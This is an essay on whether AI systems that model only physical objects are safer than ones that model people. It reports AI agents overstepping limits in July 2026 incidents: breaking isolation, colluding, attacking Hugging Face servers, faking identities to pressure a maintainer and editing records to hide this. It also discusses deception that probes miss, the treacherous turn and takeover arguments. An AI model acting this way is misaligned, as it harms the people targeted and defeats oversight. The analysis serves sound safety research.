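The programming result shows that a system can mislead people without modelling what they believe. Wen and colleagues noticed that reviewers usually tried a few simple tests on a program, so in training they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. These tests represent how people judge programs, so they count as a tiny human model. But they contain nothing about beliefs or desires, and a system that models only objects could learn from them just as well. To keep audits of such a system independent, its makers would therefore have to keep reviewers'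 habits out of its training, as well as information about minds.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who has debated human models with Garrabrant, replied to the audit argument in written comments in early 2021. He agreed that losing independent audits would increase the risk, but thought that giving the system the right aims mattered far more. He also doubted that any useful audit could be fully independent, because an audit checks whether the system's output fits what people prefer, and a system that passes must have some information about people.

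### How human models can make bugs worse

The audit argument also applies outside planned audits. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a good psychological model of people makes it easier for an AI to break into a computer that its makers believed secure, hide what it is doing or manipulate them. The model would help the AI work out which mistakes people make, which loopholes they overlook and how they will react to what it does.

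They describe modelling people as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that few changes would turn a system that does one into a system that does the other. For example, a teaching program might predict which explanations a student will find convincing, then give him the most convincing one that is true. If a bug removes the check for truth, the program will give him whichever explanation he is most likely to believe, and every other part of it will still work as designed. Shah accepted this argument. The argument also fits the experiment by Ding and her colleagues, in which teaching honest three-year-olds about beliefs was enough to make them start lying to win stickers.

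#### A reversed goal

Bugs can also change what a system aims at. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of an AI whose goal has the wrong sign, so that it seeks what it should avoid. Suppose an AI values a future in which people flourish at 100, one in which everyone is dead at 0, and one in which everyone lives in torment at −100. If a bug reverses the sign, torment gets the highest score. An AI whose goal was to solve puzzles might also behave badly with its sign reversed, and people might die as a side effect, but its goal would not direct it towards torment.

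Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* develops this idea. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. An AI that maximises human values, V, differs by only a minus sign from one that maximises −V. A calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is just as close to one that returns −34, and people deal with that by preventing errors. The same approach may be the best available against ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is also close in design to one that could destroy it. But very few goals make an AI seek something worse than death, so Yudkowsky thought designers could stay well away from them.

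Yudkowsky considered protecting the AI with a decoy, but thought this would fail. Its designers could make it believe that the worst possible event is the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. If a bug then reversed its goals, it would fill the universe with paper instead of torturing anyone. But Yudkowsky expected the AI to realise that such paper was a danger only because its own goals singled it out, and so to leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

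His alternative was to keep early AI systems from representing the whole of human values. They could learn from examples in which people give the same label, "bad", to death and to everything worse. Reversing the goals of such a system would not make it pursue anything worse than death in particular, because it could not tell death from worse outcomes. Comments on Arbital raised two problems. An AI forced to choose between death and something worse would have no preference. It may also be impossible to learn what people value without learning just as much about what they want to avoid.

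*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The system then produced "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. Its training used a model of what people liked, so reversing the reward trained it to produce what they disliked.

Shah didn't find the argument about reversed signs convincing because, he wrote, it assumes that people will build a general-purpose optimiser, give it a mathematical description of its goal and never be able to correct it. The 2019 bug shows that signs can get reversed, but it happened in an experimental language model whose makers could fix the code and retrain it. The argument is strongest for a system powerful enough to resist correction. Even then it concerns the worst case, and an AI that models people could still do less harm on average.

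#### Values as a target for threats

An AI can also become a target because it has the right values. Someone who wants to control an AI that cares about people can threaten to hurt them, and the more completely the AI represents human values, the more clearly those values show which threat would work best. Kumar and Garrabrant treat this as a security problem. An AI that cared only about puzzles would have no reason to give in to such a threat, because it wouldn't care about the people in danger. Schelling described a different kind of protection, where a threat fails because the target can't understand it.

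Shah replied that this indifference is a poor kind of safety, and that he still preferred an AI that cares about people, even though it can be threatened through them. Eli Tyre, who later moderated a conversation between Shah and Garrabrant, suggested that an AI might care about the right things and still give in to threats too easily, and that designers should keep one such flaw from leading to something far worse. Shah answered that people would want an AI to consult them before it made a huge concession, and that any reasonably intelligent AI would know this. An AI that gave in without asking would be failing to do what people wanted, and designers have to solve that problem anyway.

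### Harm inside a prediction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for moral harm that takes place within an AI's own computations. Such harm doesn't require the AI to do anything to the outside world. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that has to predict people accurately has a reason to model them in more and more detail.
2. People matter morally because of something about their minds, such as the ability to feel pain.
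3. A detailed enough model of a person might share that property, even if it wasn't a copy of anyone in particular.
4. The AI might then create, hurt and delete many such beings just to make its predictions.

An AI might model many possible versions of each person, so the number of models could be very large. A thousand models of each of eight billion people would make eight trillion. An efficient AI might not work this way, since it could calculate the probability that a crowd will take a certain exit without simulating each person in it. But parts of a more efficient model might still be detailed enough to matter morally, and nobody knows which computations would.

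One proposed safeguard is a test that Yudkowsky called a nonperson predicate. Given a computer program, it returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for many programs that are not people, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is one. A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this requirement but be useless. It is hard to find a test that meets it and can still identify complex programs as nonpersons, including reasonable models of human behaviour.

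An object-only system would avoid the risk of simulating people, but it could have internal processes that matter morally for other reasons. Arbital lists these as a separate problem for the behaviorist genie. Shah thought mindcrime mattered less than whether people succeed in building AI with the right aims. If they did, he expected them to stop mindcrime fairly quickly, though he noted that this answer relies on judging outcomes by their total value over the very long run. It is less reassuring to anyone who gives more weight to near-term harm, because a fast computer could run an enormous number of models before anyone stopped it.

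An AI that predicts agents might also create new ones. Suppose it searches for a program that predicts what a skilled planner will do. One way to predict a planner is to work out the best plan, so some programs that predict well may be planners themselves. If the AI uses one of these, it will contain a subsystem with goals that nobody chose. The imagined hostile superintelligence on Yudkowsky's list is an extreme case, because an accurate enough model of it might itself be hostile and highly capable.

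Kumar and Garrabrant considered this a small addition to the risk. Shah agreed, and doubted that predicting human preferences always increases the risk. Garrabrant later said he expected advanced systems to develop internal processes that pursue goals in any case. If he is right, leaving out human models would do little to prevent such processes.

### What overseers can tell apart

In a conversation with Shah in February 2021, published that August, Garrabrant explained his strongest reason for caution, which he thought the 2019 essay had left out. When he said that modelling people is "close" to manipulating them, he now mainly meant that overseers looking inside a system would have trouble telling the two apart. He was less concerned with how likely a system was to slip from modelling into manipulation.

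Garrabrant reasoned that overseers need a boundary with all the dangerous thinking on one side and enough useful thinking on the other for the system to be worth running. They don't have to classify every thought as good or bad. He thought reasoning about physics might differ enough from reasoning about people for such a boundary to work. With perhaps twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to recognise when a very capable system was thinking about people, and could then stop it whenever that happened.

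If an AI is allowed to think about people, its overseers have to tell honest thinking about them from manipulative thinking. Garrabrant saw no hope of doing this for a superintelligent system. To explain a transit design clearly, an AI has to work out what its reviewers know, what worries them and which arguments they will accept. It would have to work out the same things to get a bad design approved, so an overseer who saw this thinking would not know which aim it served. Garrabrant therefore wanted to forbid all thinking about people, even though much of it is harmless, because overseers might be able to enforce that rule.

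Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that misleading behaviour is hard to detect from inside a model. They tested a probe, a method for finding signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training.

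This result supports Garrabrant's pessimism about recognising manipulation, but the experiment used only one method on small models. The models might also have produced convincing errors without representing them as deceptive, so there would have been no dishonest intention for the probe to find. Garrabrant's proposal also depends on overseers being able to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people, which the experiment didn't test.

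The forbidden area might also have to extend beyond human psychology to agents in general. In the discussion after the conversation, a participant suggested that an AI could reason about agents in general and attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less worrying than reasoning about people, but still worrying. Shah agreed that anyone who took this approach should probably forbid both. Garrabrant was unsure whether a system could do powerful scientific work without reasoning about agents, and said that many plans would fail if it couldn't.

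### Does the danger come from the task or the feedback?

Shah accepted that systems are harder to oversee when their work is close to manipulation, though he was more optimistic than Garrabrant about overseeing them. He disagreed about why systems come to model people, which he thought depends mainly on their task and much less on whether people supply their feedback. For example, a system that sells products has to understand customers, but one that designs better transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even if a person gives it feedback during training.

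The approach they discussed most was Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. People break a hard problem into easier parts with the help of AI systems, and a new AI learns to reproduce their combined work, then helps with the next round. Garrabrant thought it was among the best plans available but worried that an AI trained this way would learn a lot about its human teachers.

In their written exchange, Shah had argued his case to Garrabrant using experiments in which an AI learned from a simple computer program that broke problems into parts. The AI had no reason to manipulate that program. If a person gave exactly the same feedback, the AI would learn the same things, so it would have no reason to manipulate the person either. Garrabrant agreed, but only because the tasks in those experiments were so simple. An AI that learns from people over a wide range of tasks has to predict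 how they will respond, and he considered this very similar to learning how to manipulate them.

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues complicates Shah's comparison. Programming is no more social than designing transistors, and two automated tests supplied all the scores. The model still learned to write faulty programs that people accepted, because the tests missed the same faults as the reviewers. It may not have modelled people in any depth, so Shah could still be right about how much a task requires a system to model them. But the result shows that a system can learn to mislead its reviewers even when its task is technical.

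In the conversation, Garrabrant also said that people can often judge a system's results, such as whether a bridge stands, without revealing much about themselves. To judge its reasoning, they have to show it what they regard as good reasoning, which gives it far more information about them. Shah said that he hadn't appreciated this and had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. He now guessed that judging the reasoning of a physics system might give it ten times as much information about people, though he stressed that he had made the number up. He thought the increase for a sales system would be more like 1%.

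Shah thought the main drawback of excluding human models was that overseers couldn't correct how a system reasons, because their corrections would teach it about them. They could reward it only for results, and it might then reach correct results by reasoning that none of them would recognise or approve. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger, because a system without human guidance might have to develop its way of reasoning through something like evolution, and the outcome could be alien and hard to understand.

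Garrabrant first suggested that training on human feedback might be the riskier of the two approaches, but he withdrew this during the conversation. He then said only that the two risks were different in kind and that researchers should study both, because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan. He had earlier admitted in writing that he had no good answer when people asked what to do instead of using human models.

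Shah granted that a system ignorant of people would probably be less risky, as long as it was only somewhat more intelligent than humans. But he thought this approach was much less likely to work than improving oversight, and wouldn't have put resources into it. He did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which developers could do without solving the harder problem of keeping a system ignorant of people.

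## How much harm could an AI do with physical and technical knowledge alone?

People used physics and engineering to build nuclear weapons, and poisonous gas kills people even if whoever releases it doesn't understand them. An AI that knew only physical and technical subjects could do harm in several ways, and its ignorance of people would matter more in some than in others.

Some harm would be a side effect. Suppose a company tells an object-only system to run a chemical plant as cheaply as possible, and letting a toxic gas escape at night costs less than filtering it. The system lets the gas escape without considering the neighbours. Engineers can forbid it to release that gas, but they have to anticipate each hazard themselves, because a system that doesn't know what people want cannot guess what else they would object to.

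Other harm would be part of the plan, as when the storeroom system uses gas to get the guard out of the way. The plan can also come from a human user, who can supply the understanding of people that the system lacks. A poisoner who can choose his victims, invent a cover story, keep the plan secret and talk a guard or a supplier into trusting him may need the system's help only with the chemistry. Making the system ignorant of people therefore does little to prevent this kind of harm.

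### An argument that starts from scientific ability

Rob Bensinger of MIRI uses scientific ability as the threshold for danger. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he defines "STEM-level AGI" as artificial general intelligence with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. He did not think GPT-4 had reached this level. His argument has five premises:

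1. A STEM-level AGI that understands its situation, and does not value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will soon make such systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone if they want to.
4. If breakthroughs that could prevent this are very unlikely to come in time, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.
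5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

He means breakthroughs in alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims their makers intend) and in global coordination. He calls premises 1 to 3 "strong defaults", meaning he expects them to hold unless something unusual intervenes.

Bensinger gives two reasons why an AI with almost any goal might want people dead. People could threaten its plans, and they use up and are made of resources it could use for something else. An AI that models only physical objects would be poor at judging who threatened it, but it could easily calculate that removing farms would make room for more solar panels.

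Bensinger quotes Nate Soares, also of MIRI, on the means an AI could use. Soares thinks that a mind that understood protein folding well enough could design molecular machines, because cells already contain general-purpose machinery for building proteins. He thinks the bottleneck is probably thinking rather than equipment. He adds that an AI with an internet connection could obtain money anonymously and hire people for physical tasks without meeting them. An object-only system might be able to place an order through an automated form, but it would have trouble if the supplier called to ask what the order was for.

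Bensinger does not claim that an object-only system would be enough. His premises 1 and 3 concern systems that understand their situation, which includes the people who built them and can switch them off. He expects STEM-level systems to be good at other tasks too and, by default, able to reason about any topic humans can. In a footnote he quotes Yudkowsky, who asks of a system that powerful, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?" He therefore treats scientific ability as a sign that other abilities will be present, and his argument does not establish what scientific ability could do without them.

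### Evidence from biology

Some existing AI systems come close to modeling only physical objects. Genome language models learn from DNA sequences roughly as chatbots learn from text. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two of these models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Laboratory tests of the designs yielded 16 working phages.

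The models learned from DNA sequences, which contain nothing about beliefs or desires, so designing a simple virus doesn't require theory of mind. But this virus was an easy case in some respects. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* explains that the team started from a very well-studied phage, a type of virus that does not infect people. The experiment does not show that such a model could design a virus that infects humans. People also chose the goal and did the laboratory work.

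Specialised models may also take less computing power to build than general ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, general AI tends to become more capable with enormous amounts of computing power and data, while in biology a relatively small model trained on detailed genetic or structural data can design new phages or toxins. If so, a system could become dangerous in one technical field long before it could hold a conversation.

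Protein design tools are hard for an untrained person to use, and an AI that can model people could help. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested how well general language models use these tools, and its results suggest that the best models can reduce the expertise a user needs. A language model can often work out what a beginner is trying to do from a badly worded question. A system that models only objects would mostly help users who already knew exactly what to ask for, because it couldn't infer what they meant.

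#### A trial with laboratory novices

A beginner with a language model's help still has to do the laboratory work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI makes this easier (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

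| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance as their main result, was not statistically significant. No single task showed a significant difference either, though the AI group did better on four of the five. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters.

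Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit, and they had not planned the analysis in advance. The AI group did get further through the procedures, reaching all but one of the 22 tracked steps more often than the other group did. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model.

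One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another explanation, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. The models of 2026 give more accurate advice of this kind, so the trial probably understates what current models could do. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience to stop misuse.

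AI helps beginners more with work that needs only a computer than with physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that on computer-only biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Turning good answers into a physical result was harder. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself or carried out unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen.

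### Attacks on software and on people in July 2026

AI agents can act on computers without needing a person to carry out physical steps, so their actions there are more direct evidence of what they do by themselves. Two incidents in July 2026 began as tests of hacking ability and ended with agents attacking real targets. The agents mainly attacked machines in one incident and also tried to fool people in the other.

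The larger attack targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked. They used login details they had found exposed online, exploited weaknesses in the company's software and eventually ran their own code on its servers. These steps do not seem to have required deceiving any person.

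Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking task. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

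| | Hugging Face | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Servers and login details | A software project and the people who maintained it |
| Who took part | About 700 agents working together | Mostly one agent, with a few related actions by others |
| Outcome | Agents ran their own code on the company's servers | People rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm |

The attack on machines got further than the attempt to fool people, but this does not show that technical skill is more dangerous, because the incidents involved different tasks, different defences and very different numbers of agents. AISI also warned that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert. It could not say how far the agent understood that the people were real.

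The Hugging Face attack also doesn't show what an object-only system would do, because all of these models can represent what others think, and the agents used that ability. They tried to work out what the scoring program would flag as suspicious, and they looked for ways to falsify the records they expected it to read. Some pressured other agents to sacrifice their own chances for the group.

Their reasoning about the scorer may have caused the attack. The agents had worked out the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. They did not submit the codes because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the scorer would have accepted the codes. The agents overestimated a simple program, much like the matcher who loses to a habitual opponent by assuming that she is thinking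 about him. A system that gave less thought to the scorer might have submitted the codes and stopped.

### When people notice and respond

An object-only system would probably have the most trouble with how people respond after they discover an attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. AISI's staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Polluting a river can lead to complaints, inspections and a court order, which all depend on what people believe happened and whom they blame.

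The object-only system can learn from human responses it has seen. But catastrophes are rare, so the system's records will contain few examples of how people react to one. It also has no reason to hide a harmful plan unless past experience has linked being seen with failure. Otherwise, it would choose the plan that works best physically, even if everyone in the building could see what it was doing.

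How much harm an AI could do with physical and technical knowledge alone depends on whether people get the chance to adapt. Suppose each attempt to get past some defences has a 5% chance of success. If nobody responds to the failures, an AI that tries fifty times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the chance of success next time, the AI's chance of ever succeeding stays below 10%, however often it tries. An AI that can also model minds could do better by disguising its failures as accidents or guessing which precaution people will take next.

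None of this protects people from an attempt that works the first time and cannot be undone. It also does little against harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond, or that no one notices until it is too late.

Shah had a related reason for granting, in his conversation with Garrabrant, that a somewhat superhuman system would be less risky if it were ignorant of people. He doubted that such a system could carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once they can no longer stop it. To do this, the AI has to know what would make people suspicious. Shah was much less confident about far more intelligent systems. One that sought more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, and it might learn about people quickly enough to turn on them.

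### Could technology alone give control of the world?

In the discussion after that conversation, Steve Byrnes, who was in the audience, doubted that advanced science could be enough to take over the world. It seemed to him that an AI that could not interact with people would be unable to compete with other AI systems, let alone take over, and he asked for a plausible story in which it did. He found Garrabrant's example of using such an AI to develop brain scanning helpful but not fully convincing.

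Garrabrant could not give a good story, based on physics as we know it, of how an AI could be decisive with physical and technical knowledge alone. He imagined a world in which solving one mathematical puzzle would give unlimited computing power. An AI that knew only computer science could be decisive there. He took this to mean that the answer depends on which technologies the world allows, and that nothing about intelligence itself rules the possibility out.

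Shah agreed that such an AI would probably be uncompetitive. He thought it might be possible to take over the world with scientific knowledge, but he would have bet against it, though perhaps not with 99% confidence. Ben Pace, who was relaying the audience's questions, disagreed. He thought someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have found several ways to turn them into strategic power. Shah replied that this seemed hard for anyone who was not already a major power.

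Another participant, Donald Hobson, imagined a magic map that would destroy any city he pressed. He could not see how to take over the world with it, even if he accepted enormous casualties. Pace thought the ethical route would be to offer people so much of value that they let the inventor guide what happened next.

In Pace's and Hobson's examples, a person holds the technology. Pace's inventor could write to a king, demonstrate one bomb, state his terms and promise to stop if the king accepted. An object-only system with the same bomb could set it off but could not use it to threaten or bargain. These examples are therefore better evidence about what an AI and its owners could do together than about what an object-only system could do alone.

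But a catastrophe does not require control. Hobson's map would be a very effective way to destroy the world, though a poor way to govern it. Bensinger's conclusion also requires only that people die, whether or not they obey.

An AI that killed everyone would have to do without human labour. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents plan experiments and direct the instruments. People built it, prepared its chemicals, restocked its supplies and dealt with some of its equipment failures. An object-only system running such a laboratory could learn from its records that supplies are restocked only while people are around, which would give it a reason to keep them alive. That reason would disappear if machines could do the same work, as they might if Soares is right about what mastering proteins would make possible. It would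 also not protect people from a fatal accident, or from a user who wanted others dead.

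## How well do today's AI systems model minds?

Most AI systems that people talk to are large language models, which learn by predicting text. Much of that text is about what people think and want, so a model that keeps track of beliefs will predict it better. The leading models now answer simple questions about beliefs almost perfectly, but they often fail to use their own answers. The best models of 2026 fail less often.

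### The early dispute

In early 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models a series of false-belief stories. In some of them, a person picks up a candy box that holds pencils, and the model has to predict what the person expects to find inside. Early versions of GPT had done poorly. But as Gilson (2023) reported in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, GPT-3.5 got 85% right and GPT-4 nearly 90%, about what one would expect from a seven-year-old. Kosinski concluded that something like theory of mind had appeared by itself as the models learned language.

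The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis suspected that the models had been trained on articles about these tests and had memorised the answers. Kosinski had written his own versions to prevent this, but a story with new names and objects can still have the same plot. *ToMBench* (2024) compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him.

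Changing a detail that reverses the right answer can expose a shortcut. If the candy box is made of clear plastic, for example, the person can see the pencils. Cuzzolin cites Tomer Ullman's 2023 finding that language models fail after trivial changes like this. Figures in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) show a similar problem. A small Llama 3 model got 66% right on stories about a container with a misleading label, but only 42% on control stories in which the container was open.

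Other researchers widened the tests. *FANToM* (2023) concluded from several benchmarks that language models had not yet reached human level, though worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues gave people and models tests ranging from false beliefs to irony, indirect requests and faux pas. Llama 2 outperformed people only at recognising faux pas. Later tests used balanced questions that could not have been in the training data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on one of these tests.

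### Predicting an opponent and beating him

All these tests ask questions about a character in a story. With people, a good answer usually means that the person can also act on it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this doesn't hold for language models, and they separate two abilities. *Literal* theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do. *Functional* theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They measure the functional kind by regret, the total reward a player misses by not making the best reply to her actual partner:

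regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward she gets in round t, and r\*ₜ is what the best strategy against that partner would have earned.

Riemer and colleagues' simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a perfect player would average 1 point a round. For comparison, they ran a simple learning program that keeps a table of past moves and payoffs. The scores below are 1 minus the regret per round.

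| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Score if it had acted on its predictions | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.46 | 0.93 |

Llama 2 could predict that its opponent would play rock again, but then played rock, paper and scissors about equally often. That strategy is safe but gains almost nothing. The DeepSeek model, trained to reason before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted its opponent's moves badly when asked.

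The failure may have little to do with modelling minds. In another trial, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B its opponent's next move, and choosing paper against a known rock takes no theory of mind. The model still fell 0.24 points a round short of perfect play, three times as far as the table did. The researchers attribute this mainly to difficulty reasoning over a long record of past rounds. The model did better when they left the payoffs out of its instructions and stressed that it should maximise its reward.

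The table's success also shows a weakness of the test. The table only counts moves, so a system that models only objects could do equally well against an opponent who never changes. Opponents who respond to a player's moves are a harder test. Against partners in the style of tit for tat, the DeepSeek model fell short by 0.91 points a round in rock-paper-scissors, while the table fell short by only 0.22. But the model did better than the table in a game where both players gain by coordinating.

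### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A story can also test whether a model uses what it knows about a character. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
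- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
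| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A model that scores 15% is not guessing but judging Mary as though she knew about the mould, much as young children point to where the marble really is. In a second story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. A visitor to the storeroom who made this mistake would expect the guard to know that the letter was forged, and might never try using it.

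Reminding the models of their answer to the question about awareness helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on what the character would do rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score on the judgment question rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o improved too, but still got only 42.2% of the judgments right. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less. For Claude, at least, most of the difficulty seems to lie in applying what it had already worked out about the character's ignorance to the other two questions.

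GPT-5, the newest model that Gu and colleagues tested, did worse than the older o1-preview on both of the test's applied questions. Memorisation can't explain these failures, because having read the answers would have raised the scores. Models predicted behaviour better in stories about misleading health products than in other stories, and Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training had made them more alert to that subject.

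### Have the models of 2026 closed the gap?

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested 14 models with a game that has no story to memorise. Two players who cannot communicate each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. A baker and a florist, for instance, might see "oven", "bouquet", "wedding" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

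- If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "wedding", which suits both.
- If only the baker knows the other's profession, and both players know this, they should pick "bouquet". The florist has no way to think of bakers, so the baker has to accommodate her.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick "time", the common word that has nothing to do with either.

Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word in one of 16 games on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in just 20% to 30% of games, and they usually failed because that player chose her own word or the shared one. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was instructed to think about what the other player knew.

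The game compares one leading model with 13 lighter ones, most with between 1 and 31 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The results are therefore better evidence of the gap between large and small models than of how leading models perform in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have suited its own associations. Still, a model that could not distinguish its own knowledge from its partner's would have done badly when only one of them had the relevant information.

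A second test gave a less favourable result. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put teams of AI agents, usually three, in a simulated house. Each agent could enter only some rooms, knew things the others did not, and could send only a few messages. A team succeeded if it got the objects into the right places or states. Afterwards, each agent answered questions such as what another agent thought about the fridge. The table shows the average success rates of four of the seven models tested.

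| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: questions answered | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, the seven models together answered 45% of the questions about belief correctly but completed only about 5% of the tasks, and no model completed any task on all three attempts. On the standard tasks, both averages were about 19%. Much of the difference probably comes from how Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks. A program wrote new tasks modelled on examples, and for the hard set, nine out of ten examples were tasks that leading models had already failed to complete. This favoured tasks that models fail to carry out, while the questions about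 belief became easier.

Still, the failures look like failures to use knowledge about others. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of them and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to a partner it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could. In a trial with looser quality checks, the pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5% when the private instructions told agents how to coordinate.

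The gap between answering questions about other minds and acting on that understanding has narrowed for at least one leading model in a short game, but it remains wide in longer tasks with several partners and few chances to communicate.

### What should count as theory of mind?

Researchers don't agree on what these tests should measure. Cuzzolin complains that the field never formally defined machine theory of mind, and that each project therefore built or tested whichever part suited its method. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop papers collected in *ToM4AI 2026*, describe a "ravine" between scientists and engineers on the question. At the workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on computer scientists to abandon inadequate tests.

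A key question is whether a system needs an internal model of other minds or only has to behave as if it had one. Riemer and colleagues take the second view, because a system can predict someone perfectly from clues that merely correlate with the person's beliefs. This standard is sensible for judging how much harm a system could do, since the guard loses the drum whether or not the visitor had a real concept of belief. But it doesn't help an overseer recognise when a system is thinking about people, as Garrabrant proposed, because that depends on what happens inside the system.

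### How a language model keeps track of beliefs

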